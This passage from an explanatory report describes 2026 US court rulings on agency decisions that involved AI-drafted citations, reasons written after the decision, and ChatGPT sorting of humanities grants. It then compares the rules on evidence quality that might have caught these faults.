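The people who did this check had an interest in the result, but anyone can repeat most of it using public contents pages, and the court treated the plaintiffs' evidence as unrebutted. The finding on Klaus is the least certain, because a website search could miss a 2004 report that was never put online. The wording in the declaration, that two of the articles "appear to be completely made up", leaves room for such doubt, but the wording in the legal argument filed with it, "simply made up", does not.

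### What the court decided about the policy

On 19 August Judge Christopher Cooper found the new policy likely to be arbitrary and capricious. He issued a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that stops HHS from applying the policy while the case continues. He described his conclusions as tentative because he had reached them quickly and without the agency's full record.

HealthDay's *Community Health Grants Spared for Now* (2026) put the references at the centre of the ruling, but they take up only a few lines of the 61-page opinion, and the policy would probably have failed on other grounds. The court also found that HHS had offered no evidence for requiring abstinence education everywhere, had not acknowledged how far it was departing from its earlier approach, and had left key terms undefined, such as "normalizing" sexual activity. HHS had itself written of a "near absence of body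 literacy education standards nationwide", and an agency can hardly repeat a proven programme if none exists. The court thought this probably broke the Tier 1 rule too, but did not need to decide the point.

The false references still mattered because they kept readers of the Tier 1 notice from seeing that HHS had little research to cite for body literacy.

The court did not find that HHS used AI to draft the notices, although some accounts of the case suggest it did. The plaintiffs had argued that HHS probably used AI, and the opinion points to the same conclusion by calling references of this kind "a hallmark of AI-generated citations". The inference is reasonable, since such near-misses are typical of a model's references. A careless person working from memory could also make some of these errors, though a person is less likely to invent a page range.

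At the hearing, the government's lawyer said not all programming had to address abstinence or body literacy. The court thought this might be sensible but disregarded it because it came from a lawyer and did not match what HHS had written in the notices.

The government can appeal (Cooper, *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026) but had not done so by 1 September (Crosscheck, *The Footnotes Were the New Part*, 2026). The Crosscheck article misattributes a Ninth Circuit quotation to another appeals court.

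### A ground invented afterwards: the Illinois health grants

In *Illinois v. Vought*, four states challenged cuts to public health grants that HHS administers. The official explanation was that the grants no longer fitted the agency's priorities. The judge, Manish Shah (2026), in *Order*, reconstructed what had happened from dated documents:

- On 13 January 2026 the President announced that from 1 February the government would stop payments to states with "sanctuary cities", which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement.
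- On 4 February he directed immediate action on a list of grants, and the White House budget office announced cuts the same day.
- On 5 February HHS staff began work on a "path forward" for the budget office's request.
- On 6 February HHS officials told staff to incorporate a New York Post article about the cuts into their process for aligning grants with priorities.
- HHS officials used an AI model to generate language saying that the grants did not fit those priorities, and later notified Congress and the recipients.

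The explanation therefore came after the decision. Shah wrote that the government had not explained how it chose the four states "before HHS could machine-generate its explanation". He applied a rule from a 2019 Supreme Court case about the census, under which an agency breaks the duty to give reasons if its explanation looks contrived or doesn't match the record of how it made the decision. He found that this had probably happened, because the apparent motive was hostility to the states' immigration policies, while the written reasons concerned individual health grants.

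Shah did not say in the order that using AI to write reasons is unlawful. *Plaintiffs Motion to Reassign Case* (2026), dated two days before the order, alleged that HHS had used AI to "contrive a post hoc and pretextual rationale". Shah mentioned the model in one sentence of his factual account and again in the remark about machine-generated reasons. His legal objection would have applied equally if officials had written the reasons themselves. He also accepted that an agency may properly work with others to find a legal basis for a policy it already prefers.

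A decision's stated grounds are genuine if they played some part in the choice, even if the case was written up afterwards. Ministers often decide first and ask officials to write up the case, and nobody thinks every such decision is a sham. Two announcements could be identical word for word and still differ in whether the reasons they give influenced the decision. Suppose a minister leans towards a phone ban, reads the evidence on test scores and bullying, and then has a model draft the announcement from her notes. She had those reasons before the text was written. If she instead announces the ban and an official then asks a model for reasons, the reasons were produced after the decision and played no part in it.

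Language models make it harder to detect when officials haven't reviewed cases individually, because the models can produce tailored reasons quickly. If a careful letter takes an official an hour, an agency ending 600 grants would need 600 hours to write separate letters, so an agency in a hurry would send everyone the same paragraph. HHS did something similar in June when it ended the teenage pregnancy grants, and the court called the letters "boilerplate". A model could write 600 different letters in an afternoon, each mentioning the recipient's own project, and they would look like the product of individual review even if nobody had opened the files. Detailed reasons are therefore weaker evidence of deliberation than they used to be, and dated records of what officials read and decided are more important.

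Shah's ruling is also preliminary. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Vought* lists the case as ongoing.

### A ground nobody reviewed: the humanities grants

In early April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency that funds research and culture, ended more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. In *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Colleen McMahon (2026) calls this the largest mass termination of grants in the agency's history.

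The selection bypassed the agency's normal procedure. Officials from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the Trump administration's cost-cutting group, had Biden-era grants reviewed for links to subjects such as "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI) and "environmental justice". The judge found that DOGE officials held "decisive authority" over which grants to end, according to the SDNY Blog, which covers the New York federal court. The agency's acting chair cancelled the grants based on information from subordinates, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's entry on *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*.

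Two DOGE staff members used ChatGPT for part of this work, but press accounts differ on the task they gave it. According to Reader Supported News' *Judge Rules DOGE’s Cuts to Humanities Grants Were Unconstitutional*, they asked it which grants promoted DEI but did not tell it how they defined the term. Judging what a grant promotes requires such a definition. International Business Times UK's *DOGE Used ChatGPT to Cut $100 Million in Humanities Grants* instead describes a scan for keywords such as "equity", which requires only a list of words.

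Without a definition of DEI, nobody can properly review the model's answers. Suppose a grant pays for a museum exhibition on the Underground Railroad, the network that helped enslaved people to escape. The grant qualifies if DEI means any project about a racial minority, but not if it means programmes that set out to change who works at a museum. The model has to apply some meaning and may apply a different one to the next grant, and a reviewer has no standard for calling either answer wrong. People who code a sample to measure the model's errors need a definition too.

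On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled for the grant recipients and permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations. She held that the government had discriminated on the basis of viewpoint, in breach of the First Amendment, and had violated the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of equal protection. She also held that DOGE had exceeded its legal authority. These reported grounds do not depend on AI, because officials could have broken the same rules without using it.

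Under the ruling, however, officials could not avoid liability by showing that software had done the sorting. The First Amendment restrains governments, so a court that finds viewpoint discrimination is treating the selections as the government's own, even if a chatbot made them.

Careful review can correct a false or arbitrary ground for a decision, but it cannot make an unlawful ground lawful. If the government had used a precise definition and had experts check every label, it would have known exactly which grants to end, but the terminations would still have been unlawful because it was choosing grants by viewpoint.

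All three rulings come from trial courts, and higher courts could take a different view.

### Rules that apply before anyone sues

Court cases come after a decision has been made, so governments also have standing rules on the quality of their evidence. The table gives a judgement of how four kinds of rule would have dealt with the faults in these cases.

| Rule | False reference | Reasons written afterwards | Undefined criterion |
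|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to give reasons | Yes, if someone sues | Yes, if dated records survive | Probably, if someone sues |
| US information-quality guidelines | Yes, if someone asks for a correction | No | Only if the agency publishes the results |
| UK Aqua Book | Yes, if the assurer checks sources | Only by revealing that no analysis came first | Yes |
| Disclosure of AI use | No, but it tells readers where to look | Only if it includes dates | No |

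The American guidelines, which the White House budget office issued in 2002, cover information that federal agencies give to the public. The information must be accurate, and affected people can ask for corrections. Influential scientific or statistical results must also be reproducible, which means that an independent analyst who applies the same methods to the same data should get similar results, within an acceptable margin of error. If the data are confidential, the agency must carry out especially rigorous robustness checks instead.

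HHS's footnotes would fail the accuracy requirement, and a single request for correction could have listed all five. The reproducibility standard would not have helped, because the notices contained no calculation to repeat. It would work much better for an automated estimate of a policy's effect. But the guidelines would not apply to the NEH's grant selections unless the agency published them as information, and they do not cover reasons that are accurate but played no part in the decision. They are also hard to enforce, because a federal appeals court held in *Salt Institute v. Leavitt* (2006) that the law behind them gives nobody a legal right to information that is correct.

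Britain's *Aqua Book*, which the Treasury published in 2015, applies earlier, while analysts are still working. It followed the collapse of a rail franchise competition in which officials had relied on faulty modelling. It sets out separate roles for the person who commissions an analysis, the analyst, and an assurer, who checks that the work has had enough scrutiny for its purpose. Under its guidance, analysis should be repeatable, independent, grounded in reality, objective and robust, and analysts should manage and report the uncertainty in their work.

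Under that system, someone at the NEH would have had to agree on a definition of DEI before the sorting began, because an analyst cannot design the work without one. An assurer with enough time might have checked HHS's references. The *Aqua Book* is weakest against a decision like the one in Illinois, because it sets standards for analysis, and a minister who wants no analysis can announce a decision without it. The lack of any commissioned work dated before the announcement would at least be evidence that the minister had done so.

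Disclosure rules require less. Since 2024, Australian policy has required federal departments to publish statements about how they use AI. These statements are almost no help to a reader who doubts a particular footnote, because each one covers a whole department and might disclose that staff use AI for drafting without identifying any documents.

A contract can require a consultant to disclose any AI use in a particular report. This would have given the departments that bought the Deloitte reports a reason to check the references before publication. But a disclosure clause does not require anyone to check, and it works only if the consultant knows whether its staff used AI. It also does not cover errors that people make without AI. A clause requiring the consultant to supply a copy of every cited source would have exposed the invented works whether a person or AI had made them up, without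 the buyer needing to know which.

### What courts cannot reach

A court can act only when someone with a stake in a decision brings a case. The counties in the *Hennepin* case had lost grants. The sex-education organisation had not held a grant. It could probably sue, but the judge found that it had not shown the irreparable harm needed for a temporary order. If a ministry publishes a misleading evidence review that only influences debate, there may be no one who can sue.

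The decision must also be final. HHS argued that its funding notices were not final because it had not yet chosen the grantees. The court disagreed because the notices already excluded applicants who would not comply. A consultant's report, a minister's briefing or a machine-written summary of a consultation usually has no such effect by itself, even if it determines what the minister later does.

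Whether a court can review a decision also depends on the wording of the law. HHS claimed that the choice of programmes was at its own discretion, but the court could review it because Congress had written standards into the programme, including the phrase about proven effectiveness. Where Congress gives an agency a lump sum without such standards, courts generally leave the spending to the agency. A judge might never have seen the same seven footnotes if they had supported that kind of spending.

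Even a successful challenge may not restore what people lost. Cooper left the teenage pregnancy grants terminated because it was unclear whether his court or the Court of Federal Claims, which hears contract disputes with the government, had power over them. King County had told him that unless it received money within two months, three years of work on a study of a new programme would largely be wasted. The study might have added that programme to the list of proven ones. Shah could not order payment under the health grants either. His injunction bars HHS from carrying out the budget office's directive, but the agency may still make an independent decision about the same grants. Challenges can also be slow, and humanities scholars waited 13 months for their ruling.

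An agency can also reissue a policy after a court strikes it down. In October 2025 a judge struck down an earlier version of HHS's teenage pregnancy policy, partly because HHS had not explained it, but much of that policy returned in the 2026 notices. In October 2026 lawyers for Hennepin County made the untested allegation that the government had since awarded teenage pregnancy money, out of public view and with unusual haste, to a contractor with links to Trump (Fitzgerald, 2026, *Minn. county alleges federal administration illegally awarded teen pregnancy prevention funds*).

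Finally, judges can examine only what the documents show. In the Illinois case, the government certified a record of HHS deliberating and acting, and dated messages between officials made the order of events clear. An official who asks a chatbot for reasons on a personal account, then pastes the answer into a memo dated the day before the announcement, may leave nothing for a court to find. A court may also miss a plausible error in a model's coding if no plaintiff notices it. Automatic logs that include the time of each prompt and draft would make such cases rarer.
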